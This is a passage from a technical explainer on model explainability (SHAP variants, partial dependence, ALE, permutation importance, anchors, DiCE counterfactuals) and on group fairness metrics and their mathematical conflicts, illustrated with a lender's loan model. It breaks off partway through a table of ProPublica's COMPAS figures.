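The number of feature combinations doubles with each new feature, so twenty features have about a million combinations and thirty have more than a billion. KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that works with any model, therefore evaluates only a sample of them.

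For each sampled combination, it keeps the applicant's values for the known features and fills in the hidden ones from the background data. If income is known and history hidden, it gives her income to each background applicant in turn, runs the model and averages the scores. It then fits a linear model to these averages, as LIME does, but with a weight that depends only on how many features are known:

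π(S) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |S|) · |S| · (M − |S|) ]

C(M, |S|) is the number of combinations of that size. With ten features, a combination with one known feature has a weight of 0.1, and a combination with five has a weight of about 0.0014. Very small and very large combinations get the most weight because they show a feature's effect when it is nearly alone or when it joins nearly all the others. The empty and full combinations have infinite weight, which forces the linear model to match the average score and the applicant's score exactly.

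Lundberg and Lee proved that this weighting makes the regression return Shapley values if it includes every combination of features. In the two-feature case, the line must start at 50 and end at 100, and the two single-feature scores have equal weight. The best fit assigns 20 points to income and 30 to history. It predicts 70 for income alone and 80 for history alone, but the model gives 60 and 70. The attributions add up to the right total but overstate both single-feature scores by 10 points, because an additive explanation has no separate term for the bonus.

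KernelSHAP is slow. With 2,000 combinations and 100 background applicants, one explanation takes 200,000 runs of the model, and explaining all 1,000 applicants takes 200 million. Using fewer combinations is faster but makes the estimates noisier.

For models made of decision trees, TreeSHAP avoids the sampling. It goes down each tree once, tracking how all the combinations of known and hidden features would reach each leaf instead of running each combination separately. It follows the applicant's branch when a split uses a known feature, and both branches, weighted by the share of training cases in each, when the feature is hidden. If 40% of borrowers went to a leaf worth 0.5 and 60% to a leaf worth 0.9, hiding that feature gives 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74. For boosted trees, the software explains each tree separately and adds up the attributions.

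The computation for one applicant grows with the product of the number of trees, the leaves per tree and the square of the depth. For 1,000 trees with 64 leaves each and a depth of 6, that product is about 2.3 million, regardless of the number of features. Lundberg and colleagues estimated that sampling methods would have needed almost two days of processor time on their kidney patient data, which had 333 features, to reduce the noise to 1% of the tenth-largest attribution. For interactions between pairs of features, they estimated more than three years.

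Many reviewers therefore prefer SHAP to LIME. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026), SHAP scores 5 out of 5 for leaving out features that do not influence the model, and LIME scores 2. These scores are judgements based on the literature. ChatGPT drafted them, and the three researchers revised them. The 5 applies only to exact Shapley values, so a lender that runs KernelSHAP on a small sample shouldn't assume that the score applies to its explanations.

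### What it means to hide a feature

KernelSHAP fills in hidden features from the background data, ignoring how they relate to the known features. This is the interventional version of SHAP. The conditional version fills in the hidden features only with values that fit the known ones. For a person with a high income, it would use the credit histories of people with high incomes. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), the two versions give the same results only if the features are independent of one another, which they never are in loan data.

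Janzing and colleagues have a two-line example that matters for anyone looking for bias. In the lender's terms, a model uses a single yes-or-no feature, whether income is above 35,000, and returns 1 for yes and 0 for no. Half the applicants are above that line. All of them live in the western postcodes, and everybody else lives in the eastern ones. The model receives the postcode and does not use it. For an applicant with a score of 1, the two versions give:

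| | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Score with nothing known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score with income known | 1 | 1 |
| Score with postcode known | 0.5 | 1 |
| Score with both known | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution to income | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Attribution to postcode | 0 | 0.25 |

The difference comes from the third row. In the interventional version, a western postcode gives no information about income, so the expected score stays at 0.5. In the conditional version, a western postcode implies a high income, so the expected score rises to 1. Each feature then adds 0.5 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, which averages to 0.25.

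Postcode's interventional value is correctly 0, because editing the postcode on an application would not change its score. An investigator would be wrong to conclude from this that the model treats the two halves of the town alike, since everyone in the west gets a 1 and everyone in the east gets a 0. The investigator can see from postcode's conditional value of 0.25 that it carries the information behind the score. But a model that used only postcode would also have conditional values of 0.25 for both features, so these values can't show whether the lender's model uses income or postcode. Interventional values can, because the postcode-only model would get 0 for income and 0.5 for postcode.

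To find a proxy, an investigator needs to know that the model uses a feature and that the feature carries information about a protected attribute. Interventional attributions help show whether the model uses the feature. Whether it carries that information is a fact about the town, which the investigator can establish with a simple count, like the earlier one in which guessing "group B" from an eastern postcode was right five times in six.

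The investigator could also add group membership as an extra column that the model ignores. Its interventional attribution would always be 0, but its conditional attribution usually would not be. Suppose the output is the lender's decision, with 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal, and the average is 0.70 for everyone and 0.55 for group B. Learning only that an applicant belongs to group B then changes the expected decision by −0.15, which is the difference between the group's selection rate and the overall rate. The conditional attribution mixes this difference with steps in which other features are already known. The selection rates themselves are easier to compute and read.

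Researchers have disagreed about the conditional and interventional versions of SHAP since 2017. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations, but made the calculation feasible by assuming that features were independent, which in practice gave the interventional version. Janzing and colleagues argue that this version is the correct definition, because an explanation should show how a program's inputs affect its output, and testing that means setting one input and leaving the others unchanged. They wanted to stop other researchers from trying to improve SHAP with better conditional estimates. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) cites the opposite view, that influence through a correlated feature is still influence and an explanation should include it.

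The same paper calls the choice a catch-22. The interventional version has to run the model on people who don't exist, such as a high earner in the eastern postcodes. That is harmless for the one-feature model above, but boosted trees trained without any such examples can return almost anything. The conditional version avoids this but requires a second model of how every combination of features relates to the rest, and errors in that model carry over into the explanation.

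A third version, in *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), fills in the hidden features according to cause and effect. If high earners move west, assigning somebody a western postcode would not raise their income, so postcode gets 0. If living in the west leads to better jobs, postcode gets 0.25. This distinction would interest a regulator, but the lender would first have to know which causal explanation is true, and it can't learn that from its loan records.

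TreeSHAP can give either answer without the user intending it. Its path-dependent mode, which uses the weighting by training cases described above, needs no background data. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026) note in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* that this mode can give different explanations for equivalent trees. Suppose that income and postcode match for all but a handful of applicants. A tree that splits only on income gives postcode an attribution of 0. A tree that splits on postcode first and then on income in both branches could return the same score for every possible applicant, but its postcode attribution would be close to 0.25, because nearly all the training cases in the western branch have high incomes. Supplying background data switches TreeSHAP to the interventional mode, which is slower but depends only on the model's output. This mode seems safer for a letter to an applicant, since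 it cannot attribute the score to a feature that doesn't affect the model's output.

### Choosing the background data

With background data comes another decision, which can reverse the sign of an attribution. Suppose the lender's score rises by 0.005 for every 1,000 of income, whatever the other features are. For a model like this, Lundberg and Lee showed that the interventional attribution is the weight times the distance from the background average. The refused applicant earns 30,000:

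| Background data | Average income | Attribution to her income |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 applicants | 50,000 | −0.10 |
| The 700 approved | 62,000 | −0.16 |
| The 300 refused | 22,000 | +0.04 |
| A single case with no income | 0 | +0.15 |

All four numbers are exact, but each uses a different reference. The first helps explain why her score is below the average, and the second why it is below the scores of people who got a loan, which is probably what she wants to know. The third compares her with other people the lender turned down. The fourth uses an all-zero reference, which has little meaning for a lender but is common for image models, where a black picture at least looks like an absence of information.

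An applicant with exactly the average income therefore also gets 0 for income, even if income is the most important feature in the model. Two features with the same weight can get different attributions because one value is further from its average. Some researchers consider this a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues think it makes sense, because a typical value doesn't help explain an atypical score.

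Sample size matters too. Ten background applicants may be unrepresentative, while 10,000 would make KernelSHAP a hundred times slower than 100 would. The SHAP package sometimes draws a smaller sample from the user's background data, and it has logged a message when it does so only since version 0.52.0, released in May 2026, according to SHAP's release notes. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for publishing attributions, arguing that the numbers are meaningless without the assumptions behind them. A lender could sensibly keep the same record for each explanation it sends out, including the background sample itself.

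### Plots built from many explanations

Explaining every applicant's score produces a table of attributions with one row per person and one column per feature. SHAP's plots summarize that table. The bar chart shows the average size of each feature's attributions, ignoring the sign. It is easy to read but can mislead, because a feature that changes every score by 0.01 gets the same bar as one that changes only 20 scores in 1,000 by 0.5.

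The beeswarm plot shows whether a feature has a small effect on many people or a large effect on a few. Each feature has a row containing a dot for each person, placed according to the attribution and coloured by the feature's value. Lundberg and colleagues applied it to a model of the risk of death, using health records of 14,407 people with 79 features. Many medical tests had small average attributions but long tails to the right, because an extreme result greatly raised the predicted risk for a few people. Hardly any had long tails to the left. In a loan model, a similar tail might represent the few applicants whose predictions depend mainly on a single missed payment.

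A dependence plot graphs one feature's value against its attribution. If people with the same value have different attributions, the feature interacts with others. In the mortality model, a blood pressure of 180 added more risk for younger people than for older ones. SHAP interaction values separate these interactions from each feature's own effect. In the two-feature loan case, they would be 10 for income alone, 20 for history alone and 20 for their interaction, while the ordinary SHAP values are 20 for income and 30 for history.

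The same arithmetic can divide up the model's error instead of its score. Lundberg and colleagues simulated the deployment of a model that predicts how long operations take, and partway through they deliberately swapped the labels of two operating rooms in the hospital data. The model's total error showed nothing unusual, but the part attributed to one of the rooms jumped at the time of the swap.

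All these plots depend on the choices made for the single explanations. With conditional attributions, a postcode the model doesn't use could rank high on the bar chart, and a reader who didn't know which kind of attribution the lender had used would naturally conclude that the model relied on it.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The SHAP package has mostly become faster and less error-prone. Version 0.47.0, in March 2025, sped up KernelSHAP for models other than trees. Version 0.49.0, in October, added support for tree splits on categories, and 0.52.0 included rewritten native code. Some fixes changed results, so it is useful to know which version computed any saved explanations. For example, a patch in March 2025 corrected wrong SHAP values for cases with missing data in tree models from newer versions of scikit-learn, a widely used machine learning library.

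The CoalitionExplainer, added in June 2025, lets the user group related features. Suppose the lender again stores pay twice, as yearly income and monthly salary, and explains the two-feature case with conditional attributions, so that knowing either pay figure gives the other. Credit history now comes after at least one pay figure in two-thirds of the orders, up from half. Its Shapley value therefore rises from 30 to 33.3, and the two pay figures share the remaining 16.7. If the pay figures are grouped so that they always enter together, the value for pay returns to 20 and the value for credit history to 30.

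The largest gain in speed came from outside the package, when Wettenstein and colleagues replaced the calculation at the centre of TreeSHAP, using an approach that *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026) had introduced for trees. In the two-feature case, income adds 10 if history is hidden and 30 if it is known. If history is known with probability p, income adds 10 + 20p on average, and averaging that over all values of p from 0 to 1 gives 20, the Shapley value. For a real tree, the expression is a longer polynomial, but its average over p can be computed from its values at a few well-chosen points. Eight points give the exact average if no path through the tree uses more than 16 different features. In tests on deeper trees, the error was still below what single-precision numbers can represent.

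On twelve benchmark models, the new method was between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on an ordinary processor, with a median of 3.84. Explaining 1,000 people with a 1,000-tree model of the Adult income data took 1.3 seconds, down from 7.8. For interactions between pairs of features, the median speedup was 12.86 times. Unlike the new method, TreeSHAP became numerically unstable in trees more than 32 levels deep, where its attributions no longer added up to the score. An earlier competitor, Linear TreeSHAP, was also fast but numerically unstable. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) reports that it took between 7 and 87 milliseconds per case on five text datasets, against 27 to 1,707 for TreeSHAP, but Wettenstein and colleagues report that it suffers from rounding errors.

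XGBoost (2026) adopted the new method in version 3.3.0. SHAP uses XGBoost's own code to compute path-dependent explanations of XGBoost models, so SHAP users get the faster version by updating XGBoost. However, XGBoost 3.3.0 requires Python 3.12, which is too new for AI Fairness 360, so the lender would have to compute its explanations and its AI Fairness 360 metrics in separate installations.

Models other than trees have gained less. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) lists exact algorithms for linear models, Gaussian processes and graph neural networks, each relying on some special structure in the model. For everything else, sampling remains the usual method, and researchers have recently tried to get more from each sample. One approach picks the combinations for KernelSHAP by their leverage, a measure of how much each can affect the regression. Another fits an auxiliary model,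 such as a set of trees, to the scores of the sampled combinations and then computes Shapley values from it efficiently. These values can be exact for the auxiliary model, but the lender would still have to check how well that model matches its own.

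## Effect curves, sensitivity analysis, rules and counterfactuals

If a refused applicant's income has an attribution of −0.10, the lender still doesn't know what her score would be at another income. To find out, it can change the income and run the model again. Several common methods build on this idea, differing in which inputs they change and what they record. Most of them become unreliable when the changed inputs form combinations of values that no real person has.

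### Partial dependence and individual curves

Partial dependence answers the question of how the average score would change if everyone had the same income. The software sets all 1,000 incomes to 20,000, leaves the other features alone and averages the scores. It then does the same for 30,000, 40,000 and so on. For feature j and value v,

PDⱼ(v) = (1/N) Σ f(xᵢ with feature j set to v)

where f is the model and the sum covers all N applicants.

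The average can hide opposite effects. Suppose the score rises with income for the half of applicants with long credit histories but falls for the other half, perhaps because past borrowers who reported a high income and little credit history were often lying.

| Income set to | Long history | Short history | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 40,000 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
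| 60,000 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The partial dependence curve is flat, so a reader would conclude that income doesn't matter. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) introduced individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, which avoid this mistake by drawing one line per applicant. Here, half the lines would rise and half would fall.

Goldstein and colleagues modelled data from a trial in which 156 patients received either cognitive therapy or the antidepressant paroxetine. On average, the choice of treatment made no difference to the predicted depression score, but for individual patients, switching treatments changed it by up to 3 points in either direction. The model generally predicted better results from therapy for married patients and from the drug for unmarried ones.

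InterpretML offers partial dependence plots, and scikit-learn offers these and individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots. Both kinds assume that the plotted feature is independent of the others. When it isn't, the software creates what scikit-learn's *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots* calls "absurd data points", such as a 19-year-old with a month of credit history and an income of 200,000. With ICE plots, the developer can check for this by marking each applicant's real income on that applicant's line and seeing how far the rest of the line is from any data.

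### Accumulated local effects

Comparing the average scores of real applicants who earn about 20,000 and about 40,000 avoids imaginary people, but it mixes the effect of income with that of credit history, because high earners tend to have longer histories. Suppose the score is 0.2, plus 0.005 per 1,000 of income, plus 0.02 per year of history. If people on 20,000 have two years of history and people on 40,000 have ten, their average scores are 0.34 and 0.60. Income accounts for only 0.10 of that 0.26 difference.

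Accumulated local effects (ALE), which Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed, separate the two by comparing each applicant with a slightly richer or poorer copy. The software divides incomes into intervals that contain equal numbers of applicants. It scores everyone in an interval twice, with their income at its upper and lower edge, and averages the differences. Adding up these averages from the lowest interval gives the curve:

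ALEⱼ(v) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ [ f(xᵢ with feature j set to zₖ) − f(xᵢ with feature j set to zₖ₋₁) ] − constant

The outer sum covers the intervals up to the one that contains v, and the inner sum covers the nₖ applicants in interval k, which has edges zₖ₋₁ and zₖ. The constant centres the curve on zero. Both copies have the same credit history, so its effect cancels out, and the curve rises by the correct 0.10 between 20,000 and 40,000.

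Apley tested this on 200 simulated cases with two almost identical features. For a decision tree with 100 leaves, partial dependence was badly wrong at low values because it averaged over combinations absent from the tree's training data, while ALE stayed close to the true effect. ALE also needs fewer model runs. It takes two per applicant regardless of the number of intervals, so the lender would need 2,000 runs, compared with 50,000 for a partial dependence curve with 50 points. *Statistical inference using machine learning and classical techniques* (2023) lists the ALE packages ALEPlot for R and PyALE for Python.

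ALE does not fix the flat curve, however. If every income interval contained equal numbers of people with long and short histories, their opposite effects would still cancel. ALE can also still extrapolate, since the edge of a wide interval can be far from an applicant's real income. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) built two importance scores from ALE in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, and one of them still ranked correlated features wrongly.

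### Morris sensitivity analysis

With hundreds of features, a developer may first want to know which ones deserve a curve at all. Morris sensitivity analysis, which engineers use to screen the inputs of slow simulations, is a cheap way to find out. It puts each feature on a scale from 0 to 1 and divides the scale into a few levels. From a random starting point, it moves one feature by a step Δ and records the elementary effect:

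EEⱼ = [ f(x with feature j raised by Δ) − f(x) ] / Δ

It then changes another feature, starting from the new point, and continues until each feature has changed once. It repeats this process from other starting points and summarizes each feature by the mean absolute value of its elementary effects (μ*) and their standard deviation (σ).

If incomes from 20,000 to 60,000 in the table of opposite income effects are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the elementary effect is +0.2 for a long credit history and −0.2 for a short one. With equal numbers of each, the ordinary mean is 0, but μ* and σ are both 0.2, so Morris analysis detects the effect that partial dependence missed. However, a large σ can come from an interaction with credit history or from an income curve that is steep in some places and flat in others, as *Application of Stochastic and Deterministic Techniques for Uncertainty Quantification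 and Sensitivity Analysis* (2019) points out, so σ alone doesn't show the cause.

According to *Application of sensitivity analysis in building energy simulations* (2012), a fuller analysis that divides up the variance of the output takes at least 14,000 model runs for 12 inputs, about a hundred times as many as a basic Morris analysis. But the Morris analysis gives only what *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) calls "semi-quantitative information", which is good enough for discarding features but not for measuring their effects precisely.

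InterpretML's sensitivity analysis builds on the Python package SALib. The method assumes that each feature can vary across its full range independently of the others, and it ignores how many people have each value. For example, a single applicant who earns 500,000 would stretch the income range so much that most of it covered incomes hardly anyone has.

### Permutation importance

Permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy depends on a feature. The lender shuffles the postcodes among its 1,000 applicants, runs the model again and compares the decisions with the repayment records. If accuracy falls from 78% to 75%, the importance of postcode is 0.03. In general,

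VIⱼ = (average error after shuffling feature j) − (average error before)

Both scikit-learn and the Python package ELI5 offer permutation importance, which measures how much a model's accuracy falls when a feature's values are shuffled. A feature can change many decisions and still have an importance of 0 if it corrects as many decisions as it makes wrong. A low score for postcode would therefore not show that the model treats people from different parts of a town alike.

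Correlated features can make permutation importance too low. In scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features*, a random forest classifies breast tumours with 97% accuracy, yet shuffling any one feature lowers accuracy by at most 0.012, because the model gets the same information from the other features. According to ELI5's documentation, a developer who drops every low-scoring feature could lose a whole group of useful ones. The scikit-learn example instead clusters the features, keeps one from each cluster and retrains the model, which leaves accuracy at 97%.

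The result can also be too high. Hooker and Mentch (2019) point out in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that shuffling pregnancy status in a model that includes gender creates records of pregnant men, for which the model's predictions may be far off. They simulated an outcome that was a weighted sum of ten features, five of which had a weight of 1. When two of those five had a correlation of 0.9, the pair ranked above the other three in random forests and neural networks, and frequently above a feature with a weight of 1.2.

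Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the simulation but judged the importance values by a different standard. Hooker and Mentch held that features with equal weights should have equal importance, so a plain linear model got the ranking right. Borgonovo and colleagues count only the information that a feature does not share with the others. By that standard, the importance of each correlated feature should fall from 0.167 to 0.033, and the linear model's values were too high as well. This resembles the dispute over conditional and interventional SHAP. A lender needs the first standard to check whether its model uses postcode, and something closer to the second to check whether it could manage without postcode.

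Borgonovo and colleagues measure the information a feature does not share with the others by shuffling only the part of it that the others cannot predict. In a regression of Boston house prices with interaction terms, this cut the importance of one feature from about 220 to 0.72. SHAP was also unreliable on that model. It gave the property tax rate an attribution of 448 for a house that the model valued at 6.0, because the model made absurd predictions for some of the imaginary houses SHAP used. A random forest trained on the same data was much less affected, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the model.

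### Anchors

An anchor is an if-then rule whose conditions are enough to determine a model's prediction, such as "if income is below 35,000 and credit history is under three years, then the prediction is 'refuse'". Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced the method in *Anchors* (2018) because explanations from LIME, their earlier method, do not indicate which other cases they apply to, whereas an anchor applies to every case that meets its conditions.

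The software makes altered copies of the applicant and measures a rule's precision, the share of copies meeting the conditions that receive the same decision:

prec(A) = P( f(z) = f(x) | z meets the conditions of A ) ≥ τ

Ribeiro and colleagues set τ to 0.95. Because the software estimates precision from samples, it can guarantee only that a rule reaches τ with a chosen high probability. Among rules that qualify, it gives priority to those with the highest coverage, the share of all copies to which the rule applies. If the rule above covered 120 of the lender's 1,000 applicants, it would be wrong for at most about six of them, provided the copies resembled real applicants.

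Checking every possible rule would take too long, so the search starts with an empty rule and repeatedly adds the condition that raises the estimated precision most. It uses most of its samples on candidates that are hard to tell apart, and stops when the rule's precision has reached τ with high confidence.

For a model of LendingClub loans, one anchor was a credit score of 649 or less, which was enough for the model to predict "bad loan". For a model that predicts whether released prisoners will be arrested again, one anchor was being male, black and unmarried, with one to five prior offences and a crime not against property. Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that this second model would be unfair if courts used it for bail.

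The lender could compute anchors with Alibi. The precision guarantee covers only the generated copies, so it no longer holds if next year's applicants are different. The method also has to divide incomes into bands. The Alan Turing Institute warns that it may find no rule at all if the precision requirement is too strict. Because the search is random, it can return different rules for the same person. Sovrano and colleagues gave Anchors 1 out of 5 for stability, the same as DiCE.

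### Counterfactuals and DiCE

An anchor explains what keeps the applicant refused, but escaping its conditions does not guarantee her a loan. A counterfactual does describe an application that the model would approve. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, presented DiCE, a package that searches for several at once. For k changed versions c₁ to cₖ of an application x, it minimizes

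(1/k) Σ yloss(f(cᵢ)) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K)

The first term is for validity, meaning that the model approves the changed version. It falls to zero once the score is safely past the threshold, so suggesting an enormous income doesn't reduce it further. The second term keeps the versions close to the original. For numerical features, the distance is the average change, with each change divided by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much people typically differ. Changing a category, such as the postcode, counts as 1.

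The last term rewards diversity. K is a matrix with entries 1 / (1 + dist(cᵢ, cⱼ)). For two versions at distance d, the determinant of K is 1 − 1/(1 + d)², which is 0 if they are identical and 0.75 if d is 1. The paper sets λ₁ to 0.5 and λ₂ to 1.

Take the applicant with a score of 0.55 again, and suppose that the median absolute deviation is 11,000 for income and four years for credit history. The lender finds three versions that reach the threshold of 0.70:

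| | Income | Credit history | Score | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her application | 30,000 | 2 years | 0.55 | |
| Higher income | 41,000 | 2 years | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| Longer history | 30,000 | 6 years | 0.70 | 0.5 |
| Some of both | 35,500 | 4 years | 0.70 | 0.5 |

All three are equally near, but one requires a better-paid job, another a four-year wait, and the third some of each. If DiCE were set to return two, it would favor the first two, which are furthest apart. The tie also depends on the spread of incomes in the training data. If that spread doubled, the first version's distance would halve to 0.25, and a lender that sent only the nearest counterfactual would tell her to earn more.

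Credit history had the smallest of her three attributions, at 0.04, yet a longer history would be enough to get her the loan. This can happen if her two years of credit history are close to the average in the background data.

The user can limit the range of a feature or forbid changes to it. Without such limits, the results can be useless as advice. Mothilal and colleagues show counterfactuals for an unmarried 22-year-old woman whom a model placed in the lower income group, and one of them is a married 65-year-old man with a master's degree. They also propose discarding counterfactuals that break known causal rules, such as those that pair a higher degree with a lower age.

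Changes a person cannot make may be the most useful to an investigator. In a model for bail decisions, one counterfactual for a defendant who was refused bail changed the defendant's race to Caucasian. If the lender froze the postcode, its counterfactuals would be more practical, but they would not show that the same woman in a western postcode needed an income of only 36,000. It makes sense to run the search twice, once with the postcode frozen for her letter and once with it free to change for the audit.

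In tests on four datasets, DiCE's counterfactuals were nearly always valid and up to eleven times as diverse as those of simpler methods, though further from the original inputs. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) found that all of DiCE's counterfactuals were valid on two credit datasets, but only 68% to 99% were valid on hospital data, depending on the settings. *Simple Steps to Success* (2023), which promotes a competing method called StEP, measured how far people would have to move in total. On credit card data with a logistic regression model, the average was 35.3 for DiCE and 7.2 for StEP, and some of DiCE's suggestions were unlike any real case.

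The original search method follows the gradient of the model's output, which boosted trees don't have, so the lender would need one of the gradient-free methods that the package has since added. With any method, a counterfactual is exact only for the current model and only if every other feature stays the same. If the applicant waits four years, her income will probably change too, and the lender may have retrained the model by the time she applies again.

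## Measuring and reducing differences between groups

Attributions and counterfactuals describe how a model treats single applicants. To find out how it treats groups A and B, the lender has to count decisions. Take its second, riskier kind of loan, and suppose that it again ran a trial, lent to all 1,000 applicants and compared the model's decisions with what happened:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
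| Repaid, model approves | 320 | 140 |
| Repaid, model refuses | 80 | 60 |
| Defaulted, model approves | 40 | 20 |
| Defaulted, model refuses | 160 | 180 |
| Total | 600 | 400 |

The model is right about 80% of each group, so comparing accuracy would show no difference, but most other comparisons do show one.

### Four criteria

Demographic parity requires the same selection rate in both groups. Equal opportunity requires the same true positive rate, which here is the share of reliable borrowers who get a loan. Equalized odds requires the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate, which is the share of defaulters who get a loan. Predictive parity requires the same precision, also called positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of approved applicants who repay.

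| Metric | Criterion that uses it | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Demographic parity | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| True positive rate | Equal opportunity, equalized odds | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| False positive rate | Equalized odds | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Precision | Predictive parity | 0.89 | 0.88 |

The lender could truthfully say that its approvals are equally safe in both groups, even though it refuses 30% of reliable borrowers in group B and only 20% in group A. The selection-rate ratio, 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67, makes the difference look even larger.

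*Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018) advises users to focus on false negatives when a positive decision helps people and on false positives when it punishes them. A loan helps the borrower, so the lender should worry mainly about the 80 and the 60 reliable borrowers whom the model refuses.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalized odds and equal opportunity because they considered demographic parity seriously flawed. A lender can satisfy demographic parity by approving careful borrowers in one group and random people in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect model, because a lender that could foresee every default would approve 67% of group A and 50% of group B. Equalized odds always permits a perfect model. However, demographic parity needs no record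 of who repaid, which is an advantage if that record can't be trusted.

None of the four criteria accounts for the reasons behind a score. Hardt and colleagues constructed two cases to show this limitation. In one, the best predictor combines a sensible feature with something like the language spoken at home, which matters only because it reveals the group. In the other, the best predictor is income alone, which happens to differ between the groups. Most people would judge the two scores differently, but the joint statistics of score, group and outcome are identical, so any test based only on those three must produce the same result for both.

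### How the toolkits compute the metrics

Fairlearn's main tool for measuring differences between groups is a class called MetricFrame. The developer supplies one or more metric functions, the true outcomes, the model's decisions and a column of group memberships. MetricFrame applies each function to each group's rows, then returns the values by group, the overall value, and the largest difference and smallest ratio. Because it accepts almost any metric, it can also measure what Weerts, Dudík and colleagues (2023), in *Fairlearn*, call quality-of-service harms, such as higher error rates on images of women with darker skin. MetricFrame drops the sign of differences and always picks the ratio below one, so a ratio of 0.67 doesn't show which group is worse off, and the developer has to check the values by group.

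AI Fairness 360 stores features, outcomes and protected attributes in one dataset object, and the user must declare one group privileged and the other unprivileged. Some of its metrics need only one dataset, so the lender can run them on its repayment records before training a model. They would show that 67% of group A and 50% of group B repaid. Other metrics compare a dataset of true outcomes with a dataset of predictions. Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2018), in *AI Fairness 360*, counted 71 metrics in the first release.

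The two packages can give different results for the same model. For equalized odds, Fairlearn reports the larger of the two gaps, here 0.10. AI Fairness 360's average odds difference is the mean of the two gaps with their signs kept. If group B's true positive rate were 0.10 lower and its false positive rate 0.10 higher, Fairlearn would still report 0.10, but the average odds difference would be 0.

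Metric names can also mislead. AI Fairness 360 calls the selection-rate ratio "disparate impact", which in law means a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. The ratio can't show whether a practice is justified. Fairlearn's developers avoid legal terms for this reason, and *Group Fairness Metrics*, a tutorial by one of its maintainers, warns that satisfying a metric does not directly imply legal compliance.

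Aequitas divides each group's metric by that of a reference group and checks whether the result lies between τ and 1/τ. With τ = 0.8, the permitted range is 0.8 to 1.25. Using group A as the reference gives:

| Metric | Group A | Group B | Ratio | Within range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.67 | No |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.88 | Yes |
| False negative rate | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.50 | No |
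| Share of approved who default | 0.11 | 0.13 | 1.13 | Yes |

The second and third rows contain the same information, since the false negative rate is one minus the true positive rate. Yet the lender passes if it counts the reliable borrowers it approves and fails if it counts the ones it refuses. Checking whether a ratio falls within a fixed range therefore can't replace looking at the rates themselves.

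Data scientists and policymakers who tried Aequitas before its release complained that they couldn't tell which of the many metrics to use. Saleiro and colleagues added a decision tree that helps users choose a metric by answering questions about the intended use. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) treats the popular group metrics as special cases of one general framework, so that users can see which moral assumptions come with each.

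### Why the criteria conflict

Nobody can simply ask for all of these criteria at once. Let p be the share of a group that would repay. In a group of n people, the model approves TPR × p × n repayers and FPR × (1 − p) × n defaulters, where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Among approved applicants, the ratio of defaulters to repayers is therefore

(1 − PPV) / PPV = FPR × (1 − p) / (TPR × p)

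Rearranging gives the equation that Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used to prove the conflict:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

For group A, p is 2/3 and the right-hand side is 2 × 0.125 × 0.80 = 0.20. For group B, p is 1/2 and the right-hand side is 1 × 0.143 × 0.70 = 0.10. If the lender makes precision and the true positive rate equal in both groups, only the first factor differs. It is 2 for A and 1 for B, so group A's false positive rate must be double group B's. All three measures can be equal only if both groups repay at the same rate or the model never approves a defaulter.

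In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores before a threshold is applied. They start from calibration, which means, for example, that in each group, 70% of people with a score of 0.70 repay. They also require repayers to have the same average score, x, in both groups, and defaulters to have the same average score, y, in both groups.

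If the scores in a group are calibrated, they add up to the number of people who repay, so p × x + (1 − p) × y = p, where p is the share of people who repay, x is the average score of those who repay, and y is the average score of those who do not. This gives y = 2(1 − x) for group A and y = 1 − x for group B. If x and y must be the same in both groups, both equations hold only when x is 1 and y is 0, which means the model predicts every case perfectly. If the groups had equal repayment rates, the two equations would be the same, and the model could meet both requirements without perfect prediction.

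### The COMPAS dispute

These proofs came out of an argument about COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared scores from Broward County, Florida, with arrests over the next two years. A positive prediction here labels a defendant as higher risk, so a false positive harms the defendant.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
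|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested, but labelled higher risk | 45% (805 of 1,795) | 23% (349 of 1,488) |
| Rearrested, but labelled low risk | 28% (532 of 1,901) | 48% (461 of 966) |
| Rearrested, among those labelled higher risk | 63% (1,369 of 2,174) | 59% (505 of 854) |

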